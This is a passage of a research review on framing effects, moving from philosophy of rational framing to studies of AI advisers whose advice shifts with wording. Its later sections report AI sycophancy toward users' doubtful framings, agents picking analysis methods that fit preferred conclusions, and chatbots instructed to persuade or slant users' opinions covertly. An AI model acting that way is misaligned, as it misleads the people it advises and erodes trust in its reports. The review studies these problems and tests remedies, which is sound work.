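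The journal published more than two dozen commentaries on the article. Mandel (2022), in *Framing, equivalence, and rational inference*, finds the case unconvincing because Bermúdez says little about whether the frames are equivalent. That omission is a serious problem for the Agamemnon example. "Murdering" implies that the killing is wrong, and "following Artemis's will" implies that Agamemnon has some authority for it. Someone who reacts differently to those phrases is reacting to different claims, which isn't irrational.

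Thibodeau and Holmes (2022) agree with Bermúdez that framing effects are less irrational than most people suppose, but object that he focuses on individuals reasoning alone and neglects communication. This matters for advice because Agamemnon can move between frames he already has, whereas a patient may know only the one the adviser supplied.

Another reply is that Agamemnon's preferences hold only if other things are equal. Considered simply as obedience, the sacrifice is better than abandoning the fleet, and considered simply as a killing, it is worse. He still has to make one decision that takes both into account, and it would be odd to defend a decision that depended on which phrase he had heard last. This seems the strongest objection, but it doesn't refute the most useful part of Bermúdez's argument. Looking at a choice through several frames is a good way to collect the reasons on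 each side, even if the final choice should not depend on the order in which those reasons were found.

In *Rational framing effects and morally valid reasons*, Żuradzki (2022) thinks that Bermúdez concedes too much and that rational framing effects may occur even in many of the classic experiments. If moral reasons help explain people's answers to the disease problem, then calling those answers a plain error takes a position on ethics. For example, someone who reads "400 people will die" may think about who would be responsible for those deaths, a question that "200 people will be saved" does not raise so directly.

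### Framing and moral intuitions

In a 2008 essay, the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong used framing effects to argue against moral intuitionism, the view that people can be justified in some moral beliefs without inferring them from anything else. Many people feel sure, for instance, that it is wrong to push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save five others, and they don't derive this from a theory. Sinnott-Armstrong thought such confidence was misplaced, because studies show that the wording of a dilemma, or its place in a series, can change people's verdicts, though neither can affect whether an act is wrong. Nobody can tell just by consulting an intuition whether it is one of the unreliable ones. According to Butterfill's lecture notes, the argument concludes that no moral intuition is justified without inference.

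The thesis *Sinnott-Armstrong on intuitionism* replies that the three studies Sinnott-Armstrong cites cannot show that every moral intuition is unreliable in every circumstance. It adds that even if his argument succeeds, it need not lead to moral scepticism, because a belief that needs independent support may get it.

Much depends on how many moral judgments change with the wording. The philosopher Joshua May argues that framing affects only a minority of them, and those only slightly. McDonald, Yin and colleagues (2019), in *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?*, dispute May's estimates and argue that framing would cause trouble even if they were correct. Even a minority can matter. Suppose 20 percent of people would call an act wrong under one wording and permissible under another. If the question has one right answer, each of them is mistaken under one of the wordings, so at least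 10 percent of all verdicts across the two wordings are mistaken.

Most experiments cannot measure that 20 percent, because each participant sees only one wording. If 30 percent of people would switch from "permissible" to "wrong" and another 20 percent would switch the other way, the two groups differ by only 10 points, although half the people would change their verdict. So in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tested four types of moral framing by giving the same people both versions, and they think the results strengthen the evidence. This design can still miss some of the effect if people remember their first answer.

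Counting changed verdicts may also miss some effects of framing. Andow, in *Reliable but not home free?*, points out that framing can alter how strongly people hold an intuition even when their verdict stays the same. Andow (2019) later tested whether people are steadier about which features of a case matter morally than about whether an act is permissible. The results were not strong enough for a confident defence of intuitionism, but Andow thinks they shift the burden of proof to those who say that framing badly affects intuitions about relevance. An adviser might therefore get a more stable answer by asking people what matters to them in a case before asking what they should do.

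Sinnott-Armstrong's argument assumes that wording cannot change the right answer, which seems correct when the facts and reasons are the same. But an adviser can't use the argument to work out which wording leads people to that answer. With survival rates, the adviser can give both the survival rate and the death rate. With a moral question, as with the disease problem, people can't tell from seeing both wordings which answer to give up. The adviser can't defer to professional philosophers either, because they are about as susceptible to framing as other academics.

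Suppose the heart patient is unconscious after surgery and doctors ask his daughter whether to turn off the ventilator. She says, "I can't kill my father." An adviser could reply that she would only be withdrawing treatment. Many doctors would consider that description more accurate, and it might spare her a lot of guilt. But she is struggling with the moral difference between killing and letting die, and the adviser would be settling that question for her while appearing to correct her wording.

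### What advisers can restore and lessons can teach

When a neutral description exists, an adviser can supply it and others can check it. They can confirm that the survival and death rates add up to 100 percent, that they describe patients of the right age, and that the figures for declining treatment appear next to them. Otherwise, the correction is another frame, which the adviser can still offer as another way of looking at the choice. The daughter's adviser could say that some people see turning off a ventilator as killing and others as allowing a death, and then ask what her father would have said.

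Corrections can go wrong even when nobody disputes the facts. In *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 597 American adults a short report on research showing that girls and boys perform equally well at maths. In one version, girls did "just as well as" boys, and in the other, boys did just as well as girls. The first version makes boys the standard that girls have to reach, even though it sounds like a rebuttal of a stereotype. Participants then said which sex they thought was naturally more skilled, and picked out the parts of the report that had influenced them.

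| Did they pick out the comparison as an influence? | Chose boys after "girls do just as well as boys" | Chose boys after "boys do just as well as girls" |
|---|---|---|
| No | 77 percent | 35 percent |
| Yes | 51 percent | 29 percent |

People who were better at working out what such sentences imply were more likely to be swayed by them. Those who noticed the comparison were less affected, but this held across both experiments only when the sentence invoked a stereotype they could reject. Evidently, noticing the influence was not enough without a reason to resist it.

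This is a problem for any course that teaches people to discount frames. To do that correctly, people have to know the direction and size of a description's bias, and those who overestimate it will overcorrect. Holmes and colleagues note that some people did this in earlier experiments, rating the group that the sentence used as the standard as less able. Comparing two descriptions takes less guesswork, because the reader looks for what each one includes that the other leaves out. Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) point out in a review that people can always reframe an issue for themselves. They may need help thinking of the alternative, though, and whoever suggests it has some influence over the result.

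Training doesn't avoid the problem of neutrality, because someone has to decide which answers count as errors. Daniel Kahneman wrote that people who show framing effects wish they could avoid them. McKenzie and colleagues find little evidence for this. In two experiments Deborah Frisch published in 1993, 69 percent and 47 percent of people who answered the disease problem inconsistently agreed afterwards that the two versions should be treated alike. McKenzie and colleagues asked people to rate the same minced beef as "85% lean" and as "15% fat", and 45 percent gave different ratings. When the researchers showed the two descriptions side by side and explained that only the wording differed, just 15 percent of participants changed a rating. In another of their experiments, slightly more than half of participants thought it was in a patient's interest to be influenced by whether a doctor mentioned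 cures or failures.

Such surveys make it harder to treat every shift between two wordings as a mistake that people would want a trainer to remove, but they don't prove that the participants were right. McKenzie and colleagues warn that the answers may depend on how they worded the arguments for each side, and they cite another study that used a different method and got rather different results.

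In a framing course, if a patient accepts surgery when told the survival rate but refuses it when told the death rate, the trainer should ask why before marking the answers as an error. The patient may have taken "survive" as a hint that the doctor recommends surgery, in which case the useful lesson is to ask how patients do without the operation. If the patient has never decided how much independence is worth compared with extra years, practice at converting survival rates into death rates won't help them decide, but a conversation about how they want to spend the coming winter might.

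## Do AI advisers correct their users' frames or pass them on?

The heart patient will benefit from a conversation about what he wants only if the adviser does more than repeat his description of the choice. If he asks about an operation that "kills one in ten people", an AI adviser might advise against surgery, although it would have recommended surgery if he had said that nine in ten survive. It might also leave a doubtful assumption unchallenged, such as the idea that he is safe if he stays at home.

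Researchers detect advice that shifts with wording by comparing a model's answers to two versions of a question, but they can detect an unchallenged assumption in a single answer. A model can avoid one of these faults and still have the other. For example, it could recommend surgery under both wordings without mentioning what happens to patients who decline.

### Advice that shifts with the wording

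In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 imaginary decisions about healthcare, money, education and careers, and legal or consumer rights. Each decision had a 20, 40, 60 or 80 percent chance of turning out well. The gain version gave that chance, and the loss version gave the chance that the good outcome would not happen. A neutral version avoided words such as "success" but still gave the chance of the good outcome. Seven models answered all 2,880 prompts with "yes", "no" or "uncertain", and rated the risk from 1 to 5.

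The answer differed between gain and loss wording in 32.4 percent of cases, but switched between "yes" and "no" in only 0.63 percent. In 92 percent of the changes, "uncertain" under gain wording became "no" under loss wording, or "yes" became "uncertain". So a patient who asks about deaths rather than survival will rarely get the opposite advice, but will often get more discouraging advice. Three human raters, who compared 140 pairs without knowing which wording had produced which answer, also found that answers to loss wording made the action sound riskier and told the user more firmly what to do.

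All seven models changed some of their recommendations when the wording changed. Qwen3-VL-235B did so in 22 percent of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 23 percent, GPT-5 in 33 percent and GPT-4o-mini in 63 percent. Some of these changes could have been random, since a model may answer the same question differently each time, so Zhang and colleagues asked three of the models each question several times in conversational language. Answers to the same wording disagreed 7 percent of the time and answers to different wordings 34 percent of the time, which suggests that most of the changes came from the wording.

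The wording mattered most when success was unlikely. Loss wording raised the average risk rating by 0.54 points when the chance of success was 20 percent, but by only 0.11 points when it was 80 percent. The heart patient's 90 percent is outside the range tested, but the trend suggests that his wording would affect the advice less than the wording of someone considering a treatment that will probably fail.

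### Sure options and gambles

In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026), models made choices like those in the disease problem. A disease outbreak, a financial loss, a storm or a wildfire threatened 600 units of something, and the model could save a third for certain or gamble on saving all 600. Depending on the condition, the model either had no further information or could first read up to two, three or four of seven cards about matters such as cost, timing and the worst case.

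The table shows how many percentage points more often each model chose the sure option under gain wording than under loss wording. Each figure comes from about 240 choices.

| Model | No cards | Up to 2 cards | Up to 3 cards | Up to 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
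| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

More information usually went with a smaller framing effect, though GPT-4o-mini was more sensitive to wording with four cards than with none. The trend doesn't prove that information made the models less sensitive to wording, because most of the cards gave reasons against the gamble. The models already tended to choose the sure option under gain wording, so a push towards that option would narrow the gap by itself.

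For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, most of the effect that remained with cards came from one description, "400 people will die for certain". Both models chose the sure option at least 96 percent of the time in every other scenario, but in that one GPT-4.1 chose it only 73 percent of the time and GPT-4o only 66 percent. Either the word "die" has a special influence, as it seemed to in the experiments on people, or the models had learned from their training data how people usually respond to this famous problem.

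Chandramouli and Gernand also gave the four original scenarios and the cards to 198 students. When students opened no more than one card, they chose the sure option 69 percent of the time under gain wording and 49 percent under loss wording. That 20-point gap is smaller than any of the models' gaps without cards, but the comparison is loose because the students always saw the gain scenarios first, each topic had only one wording, and students decided how many cards to open. The many earlier studies of the disease problem provide better evidence on people, and their average gap was 22 to 26 points. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to that. The other five models appear to have been more susceptible to framing than people usually are, at least when they had nothing else to read.

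Models, like people, became more cautious under loss wording in the advice study but more willing to gamble in this one. A developer therefore can't fix the problem by making a model slightly more optimistic whenever a user mentions losses.

### What reasoning and instructions change

Some models resist these effects better than people do. Chandramouli and Gernand cite Ge and colleagues (2026), who compared 20 models with people on matched risky choices. The wording influenced conversational models but had little effect on reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The six models in the card experiment all answered without doing this.

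Reasoning gave less protection against framing in the advice study, where GPT-5, a reasoning model, changed its recommendation in a third of cases. The tasks may explain the difference. In the disease problem, a model can use simple arithmetic to check that the two wordings are equivalent. Arithmetic can't settle whether a 40 percent chance of failure should lead to a "yes" or a "no", so the wording can influence the answer more.

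Zhang and colleagues tried two remedies on three models. Telling the models to work out both probabilities and base their advice on them reduced the share of changed recommendations from 34 to 23 percent. Adding the missing probability to the question, so that it stated both, reduced the share to 7 percent, about the same as when the models answered identical wording repeatedly.

*Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 24,000 two-option dilemmas in ethics, medical triage, law and personal obligations, then rewrote them to favour the option a model had not chosen. Some versions appealed to different values, some contrasted short-term with long-term consequences, and others used more vivid language. Three small open models changed their decisions in 22, 29 and 32 percent of cases.

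These figures overstate the effect of framing, because ordinary paraphrases changed many decisions too. Appeals to different values changed 36 to 47 percent of decisions, compared with 18 to 22 percent for paraphrases, while vivid language had little more effect than a paraphrase. Some rewrites also changed more than the wording. In one, a post containing harmful ideology became "a contested idea raising an open debate". This is at least emphasis framing, and a model could reasonably decide differently after reading it.

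When Hwang and colleagues told the models to judge objectively, the share of changed decisions rose to between 51 and 53 percent. Asking for reasons before the decision also made the results worse. With two options, choosing at random would change the decision half the time, so the instruction to be objective may have made these small models erratic rather than more suggestible.

Altering the models' internal activity did help. The researchers identified the pattern that appeared when a model described its own values, and strengthened it during each decision. They also removed patterns linked to urgency and vividness, and added a prompt to rely on core values. The share of decisions that changed fell to between 13 and 21 percent. A developer could do this, but not a patient using a finished product.

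Other biases respond to instructions just as unevenly. In *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), warnings greatly reduced three models' tendency to pick the first option on a list, but slightly worsened errors of judgment such as anchoring. A company that adds "be objective" to its model's instructions therefore has to test whether it works.

### The same data under different names

A user's description can also affect how an AI system analyses evidence. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, Yang (2026) asked four AI agents that could write and run code to analyse sets of invented data. In the medical task, an agent had to decide from 20,000 health records whether an exposure caused throat cancer. Yang labelled the exposure alcohol in some runs, COVID-19 vaccination in others and X in the rest, but kept the numbers identical. Before the experiment, all four agents had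 rated alcohol as the most likely cause and vaccination as the least likely.

The data contained a real harmful effect. Three agents, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GLM-5.2, consistently found it when the exposure was alcohol but often missed it when the exposure was a vaccine. Yang found that the agents' choice of method partly explained the difference. The records included medication and clinic visits from after the exposure, and adjusting for these hid some of the harm. Claude Opus 4.8 preferred an analysis that made this adjustment in 66 percent of vaccine runs and 6 percent of alcohol runs.

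Some of this difference is defensible, because "alcohol" and "vaccine" name different things and a good analyst demands stronger evidence for a surprising claim. But a claim being surprising doesn't justify using a worse method to test it. Yang also built data with no real effect, in which the same flawed adjustment falsely suggested harm. GLM-5.2 then preferred the flawed analysis in 20 percent of alcohol runs and in no vaccine runs. Its choice of method seemed to depend on the conclusion it supported.

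Clearer instructions reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. With the original instructions, GLM-5.2 reported harm in every alcohol run and in 12 percent of vaccine runs, a gap of 88 points. Yang then specified which effect the agent should estimate, and the gap fell to 72 points. Pointing out which measurements came after the exposure reduced it to 54 points. These figures are for one model on one task.

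The remaining agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, did much better. The label did not affect its yes-or-no conclusions in the medical task or in a task about military forecasts, but it did somewhat in a task about election fraud. According to Yang, the agent often applied a fixed analysis rule whatever the early results suggested.

### Assumptions that go unchallenged

An adviser could give answers that never shift and still accept everything its users assume. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measures this as part of a benchmark for social sycophancy, defined as excessive protection of the user's self-image. An earlier version, *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of a longboarder who wants to become more fearless after some bad falls and a near miss with a car. A reply that accepts the framing offers tips on losing fear, while one that challenges it points out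 that some fear is sensible.

Another model, GPT-4o, labeled each reply 1 if it accepted the user's framing and 0 if it challenged it. A model's score is its average label minus the average for human replies to the same questions. On 3,027 requests for advice, 11 models accepted the framing 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for people, so the models' average score was 0.28. Three human annotators checked a sample of GPT-4o's labels, and the majority of them agreed with GPT-4o at least 83 percent of the time.

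The 88 percent is not a failure rate, because many people who ask for advice describe their situation well. That is presumably one reason human respondents also accepted most descriptions. A second dataset is more revealing because its 3,777 statements, taken from an online advice forum, rest on doubtful assumptions, such as "I think my partner doesn't care about me". The models failed to challenge the assumption in 86 percent of cases. Cheng and colleagues had no human replies for comparison, so they used an arbitrary baseline of 50 percent.

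The strongest evidence comes from 1,591 personal conflicts, each told from both sides. One account came from the person forum users had sided with, and GPT-4o wrote the other from the opposing party's point of view. On average, the models accepted both narrators' framing in 76 percent of the conflicts. If the heart patient complained that his daughter was bullying him into surgery, and she complained that he was giving up on life, many of these models would probably accept both accounts, leaving father and daughter each thinking that an outsider agreed with them.

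When forum users had judged the writer of a post to be at fault, Gemini 1.5 Flash accepted the writer's framing 21 points less often than human commenters did. The other ten models accepted it more often than the commenters did.

### Why models accept frames, and what researchers have tried

A common explanation is preference training, in which developers show people pairs of answers and train the model to produce the kind people prefer. If people like answers that agree with them, the model learns to agree. Cheng and colleagues examined several collections of these comparisons and found that the preferred answers contained more emotional reassurance and more vague guidance, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing. Preference training may therefore explain flattery better than it explains unchallenged assumptions. Models may also accept frames because developers train them to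 answer the question asked, which usually means accepting its premise.

Cheng and colleagues told GPT-4o to be less accepting of users' framing "when it is appropriate to do so", but the model was poor at judging when to challenge it. Its scores imply that it accepted the framing of only about 2 percent of ordinary requests for advice, which seldom needed a challenge, and about 98 percent of statements with doubtful assumptions. People accepted the framing of 60 percent of the ordinary requests.

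Asking GPT-4o for two opposite perspectives worked better, reducing acceptance of the doubtful assumptions from about 84 to 21 percent, though someone in distress may not want a debate. Rewriting the user's question in the third person helped with the doubtful assumptions but not with the posts whose writers were at fault.

The researchers also retrained a small Llama model on pairs of answers, rewarding the answer that handled the user's framing the way people had, but this had little effect. Rewarding better answers on framing, reassurance and vagueness together reduced the model's acceptance of doubtful assumptions from about 82 to 35 percent. This is the most promising result here, but it comes from a single small model, which still accepted most of the framing in ordinary requests after retraining.

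### How newer models score

GPT-5 left about 95 percent of the doubtful assumptions unchallenged, more than any of the other ten models, although OpenAI said it had trained the model to be less sycophantic. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) suggests an explanation. Of the 70 papers it reviewed, 44 studied models that openly endorse a user's factual error or abandon a correct answer, and only 11 studied models that carry on without correcting a false premise. A developer can reduce the first problem without reducing the second. The two kinds of test can even rank models in opposite orders. Gemini was the most sycophantic model on a benchmark of giving way to factual objections and the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT.

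In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) tested newer models on 1,000 of the posts whose writers were at fault. They sent each post through both the programming interface for developers and the app or website for the public. The table shows how often each model accepted the writer's framing.

| Model | Programming interface | Public app or website |
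|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 63 percent | 93 percent |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45 percent | 60 percent |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63 percent | 59 percent |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62 percent | 63 percent |

These percentages are probably too high. GPT-4o again did the scoring, and it found accepted framing in 53 percent of a sample of 100 replies, while two people who scored the same replies found it in 31 and 36 percent. But GPT-4o scored both columns, so scoring error is less likely to explain ChatGPT's 30-point difference. Klem and Peters could not tell what caused the difference, but they suggest that companies may give their public products extra instructions to be warm and supportive.

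Reasoning may help here too. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, a student project by Wang, found that the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 was less inclined to side with whoever was telling the story. But this is one small project, and siding with a narrator is not quite the same as accepting their description.

### Testing an adviser with paired questions

A mandate that AI advisers correct their users' descriptions relies on the advisers to resist those descriptions themselves. The models in these studies often could not. If the words "kills one in ten" have already tilted a model against surgery, it may add the survival rate to its answer and still discourage the operation. It would be safer to put both rates into the question before the model answers, which software could do automatically whenever a user gives a percentage. But software can't calculate the other side of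 "my daughter is bullying me". Someone has to judge whether to challenge that description, and models have so far done this badly.

Compliance is easier to test with an AI adviser than with a human one. Zhang and colleagues collected about 20,000 answers, each in a separate conversation, so no model could recognize the second version of a question, whereas a surgeon asked both versions would. Paired questions could therefore turn a vague rule into a measurable limit. One such rule, in OpenAI's Model Spec, is that phrasing should not change the facts in an answer.

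The studies also show how such a test could mislead. Counting only reversals from "yes" to "no" would have missed 98 percent of the changes in the advice study. Results from a single pair of wordings could also be badly wrong, because paraphrasing the card scenarios moved one model's gap by as much as 50 points. Testing ChatGPT only through the programming interface would have made it look far more likely to challenge its users than the public version was. A test that included only questions with doubtful assumptions would give a perfect score to a model that challenged everything, so it needs matching questions whose assumptions are sound.

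A regulator could limit how much a model's advice may differ between wordings of the same question, and check each new model before its release. The heart patient's adviser could pass that check and still use figures from the wrong age group.

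## Can forewarned users resist an AI adviser's own framing?

Paired questions can reveal whether an adviser's recommendations shift with the user's wording, but they would not detect an adviser that slants its own descriptions the same way for everyone. Suppose the heart patient's adviser tells every user that 90 percent of patients survive the operation and never mentions that 10 percent die. Its answers would be consistent, and the patient would have to resist the slant himself. The easiest way to help him is forewarning, or telling him before the conversation that the adviser may influence him. Two large experiments from 2026 produced conflicting results on whether this works.

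### A warning that failed and a warning that worked

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026), in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, studied 2,582 people who wrote about public issues, many of them with an AI assistant instructed to favour one side. In the first experiment, as Dolan (2026) describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardized tests in education. As some of them typed, the assistant suggested phrases of about 24 words in favour of the tests, which they could add by pressing tab. Others wrote without help, or first read a list of the assistant's arguments. On a five-point scale, people who wrote with the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than people who wrote without help. Reading the list had a weaker effect.

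In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. If someone typed "In my view", the assistant might add that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Constitution. The researchers had recorded everyone's opinions weeks earlier. The opinions of people who used the assistant moved towards its position, while those of people who wrote alone did not. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of those who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced. The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others straight afterwards, but neither group's opinions shifted any less.

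The experiment was probably large enough to detect the effect of a warning that halved a half-point shift in opinion, but it could easily have missed a reduction of a quarter. If the researchers split the 1,097 people evenly among four groups (no assistant, assistant only, warning before, explanation after), and individual changes of opinion varied by about one point, the estimated effect of the warning would have a margin of error of about 0.17 points.

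Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, had much more success with 3,208 Americans. Participants gave their opinion on a political topic before and after discussing it with a chatbot for at least three exchanges. The chatbot had instructions to argue against their first answer, or in a random direction if that answer was near the middle of the scale. In the first study, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. In the second, 1,216 people talked with Grok 4.5 about one of 15 questions on topics such as the minimum wage and background checks for gun buyers.

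Before the conversation, some participants read that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can have motives beyond informing people, and may emphasize one side of an issue. The warning added that they "can be 'prompted' to persuade or manipulate." Across both studies, warnings reduced the change in people's opinions by 48 percent (95 percent confidence interval 37 to 60 percent).

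In the second study, a third group read the same warning and was also told which side the chatbot would take. The general warning reduced the shift by 3.2 points on a 100-point scale and the more specific one reduced it by 3.5 points, which is not a detectable difference (p = 0.86). Each estimate has a margin of error of more than three points, so the study could have missed a modest benefit from telling people the chatbot's side.

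The figure of 48 percent is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. Orchinik and Rand calculated a percentage for each topic or type of appeal and then averaged the percentages. When they averaged the raw differences instead, the warnings reduced the shift by 2.06 points, about a quarter of the average unwarned shift of 8.42 points. The two methods weight the topics differently, and the size of the unwarned shift varied a lot. Some of those 8.42 points may not be persuasion, because people who give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one the next time, and the chatbot usually argued towards the middle. If so, the warnings removed a larger share of the real persuasion than the raw figures imply.

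| | Williams-Ceci and colleagues, second experiment | Orchinik and Rand |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Writing an essay with suggested phrases | Discussing a topic with a chatbot |
| Models | GPT-4 | GPT-4.1 and Grok 4.5 |
| When people gave their first opinion | Weeks before | Just before the conversation |
| Subject of the warning | The assistant's bias | Persuasion, manipulation and one-sided information |
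| Effect of the warning | None detected | About 48 percent less change |

### Topics, models and the wording of the warning

The topics are unlikely to explain the disagreement. Both teams used contested political questions, including the death penalty. Orchinik and Rand found no sign that warnings worked better on some topics than on others, though their second study had only about 80 people per question, split across three groups.

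Differences between the models don't seem to explain the mixed results either. The warning failed against GPT-4 but worked against two newer models, which is the opposite of what we might expect if stronger persuaders were harder to resist.

The wording of the warnings is a more plausible explanation. Accounts of the failed warning differ. Science News compares it to the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, and Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* describes it as a warning about misinformation. But Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told the magazine that they had warned people the AI would be biased. If the warning was mostly about mistakes, it gave people little reason to distrust a suggestion that was true but one-sided. Orchinik and Rand's warning gave people that reason by mentioning motives and selective information.

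Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, provide the best evidence that the content of a warning matters. They had 1,500 British adults each discuss one of 60 policy issues with GPT-5.6 Terra, which was instructed to persuade them with facts and to hide that it was doing so. One group saw no notice. A second group saw a label, before and throughout the chat, saying they were talking to an AI. A third group saw the label, a statement that the chatbot "is instructed to change your opinion", the position it would promote, and its instructions.

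Opinions moved by 12.6 points out of 100 with no notice, 13.1 with the label and 6.3 with the full disclosure. The disclosure combined several pieces of information, so the experiment can't show which one mattered. Orchinik and Rand's second study suggests that people can benefit from a warning about persuasion without knowing which way the persuasion pushes.

The label's failure matters in practice because, since August 2026, the EU AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are dealing with AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that participants learned nothing new from the label. At least 98 percent of participants in every group, including the one without a label, knew they had talked to a chatbot.

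That can't be the whole explanation, because labels also fail when they give people new information. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and named no author for the rest. Only 31 percent of those who saw no author thought an AI had written the message, whereas 95 percent of those who saw the AI label believed it. The messages moved opinions by nearly 10 points on average, and the AI label changed that effect by only 0.11 points (p = 0.91).

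Earlier findings were more mixed. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) includes an experiment in which people found arguments less persuasive when they thought an AI had written them. But readers can't tell whether an argument is one-sided just from knowing that a machine wrote it, so the newer results make sense.

Warnings about an AI's mistakes can work when people can see the mistakes. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked people to imagine they were clinicians and classify tissue samples for an invented disease, with help from a faulty AI. Participants who read a general warning about AI errors and biases were less likely to adopt the AI's bias. They could check each suggestion by looking at whether the sample had more dark or light cells. Someone reading a one-sided case against the death penalty can't check for bias this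 way, because every sentence in it may be true.

### Writing the words oneself

The other plausible explanation is that writing with an assistant differs from talking to one. In a conversation, the chatbot makes a claim and the user answers it, so a user who expects persuasion has something to argue against. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants reported more counterarguing when they knew the chatbot's purpose. A suggested phrase instead appears as a possible ending to the user's own sentence.

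Sterling Williams-Ceci, who led the writing study, told Dolan that co-writing could change opinions in several ways. People may adjust their opinion to match what they have written, to avoid an uncomfortable inconsistency. They may infer their opinion from their essay, as they might infer someone else's. Or the assistant's arguments may come to mind more easily afterwards. A warning beforehand wouldn't necessarily prevent any of these once the person has written the essay.

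The list's weaker effect supports this explanation, because the list gave people the assistant's arguments without involving them in the writing. But about 30 percent of the assistant's users in the first experiment accepted none of its phrases, and their opinions shifted too. Reading the suggestions may have changed what they wrote, or it may have persuaded them directly. The team's earlier paper, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), found that people rarely notice this kind of influence. Most participants were unaware of the model's opinion. Waldron's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) reports that people who used the slanted assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it as people who wrote alone.

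How Orchinik and Rand measured opinions may also explain part of their success. Someone who has just read that a chatbot may manipulate them can guess why the researchers are asking the same question again, and may repeat their first answer to avoid looking gullible. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants could have done the same. That would have been harder in the second writing experiment, because people had given their first answer weeks earlier. In Orchinik and Rand's first study, participants also decided which of two charities should receive $100. People have less reason to fake that choice, but it was only one of five items in a combined score.

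One experiment could test these explanations together. Researchers would use the same model, topics, and arguments throughout, record opinions weeks in advance, and randomly assign people to write with the model or talk to it. In each task, a third of the people would get no warning, a third the usual notice about mistakes, and a third Orchinik and Rand's warning about persuasion.

If the effect depends on the warning's wording, the persuasion warning should work in both tasks and the notice about mistakes in neither. If it depends on the task, the persuasion warning should work in conversation but not in writing. If the persuasion warning fails in both tasks, the earlier success may have come from people repeating their first answers. Assuming opinions vary as much as they did in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, about 330 people in each of the six groups should be enough to detect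 a warning that halves the shift in one task and has no effect in the other.

### Teaching people how models learn

A tutorial has more room than a short warning to explain why a model might be persuasive or biased. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested LLMimic, a game of about 15 minutes in which people play a language model going through its training. Players predict the next word of a text, then imitate example answers, then choose the answer that would earn a higher reward. They also see how a model can learn stereotypes and produce emotional or personalized appeals.

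Fan and colleagues assigned 274 Americans to play the game or watch a video about the history of AI. Each person then interacted with a GPT-4o agent that either asked for a donation to Save the Children, tried to get money for no particular cause, or helped them book a hotel while marking certain hotels as "Featured". No one paid real money. They counted people as persuaded if they agreed to pay or picked a hotel the agent was promoting.

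Playing the game lowered the odds of being persuaded by 42 percent (p = 0.045). Odds are the number of people persuaded divided by the number not persuaded, so the share of people persuaded fell by less than 42 percent. Among people who had watched the video, 32 percent paid the agent that asked for money without a cause. If the average reduction in odds applied to that agent, about 22 percent of people who had played the game would have paid it. The estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from a 1 percent to a 66 percent reduction in the odds.

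The game raised people's ratings of their own knowledge of AI, but those ratings didn't predict who resisted. Trust in AI fell by similar amounts after the game and the video, so the drop in trust doesn't explain the difference between the groups either. As with the debiasing games and videos, what people can say about a subject may be a poor predictor of how they act.

### Resistance is not the same as discernment

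A user who distrusts everything an adviser says will resist its slanted advice but also lose its good advice. Suppose an adviser answers ten questions, eight well and two with a slant, and the user normally accepts every answer. If a warning makes the user reject half the answers at random, they will, on average, avoid one slanted answer and lose four good ones. To improve the user's discernment, the warning has to make them reject a larger share of the slanted answers than of the good ones. An experiment can measure this only if it includes both kinds of answer.

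Neither of the two main experiments tested whether warnings reduce useful persuasion, and Orchinik and Rand call for research on this. They found that trust in generative AI fell by only 0.83 points out of 100, a change small enough to be due to chance. That is mildly reassuring, but people can keep their general opinion of AI and still dismiss what a chatbot tells them in a particular conversation.

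In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who each held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as the idea that every job an immigrant takes is one fewer for citizens. They had GPT-4.1 try to change the participants' minds, with instructions to be as persuasive as possible without deceiving them.

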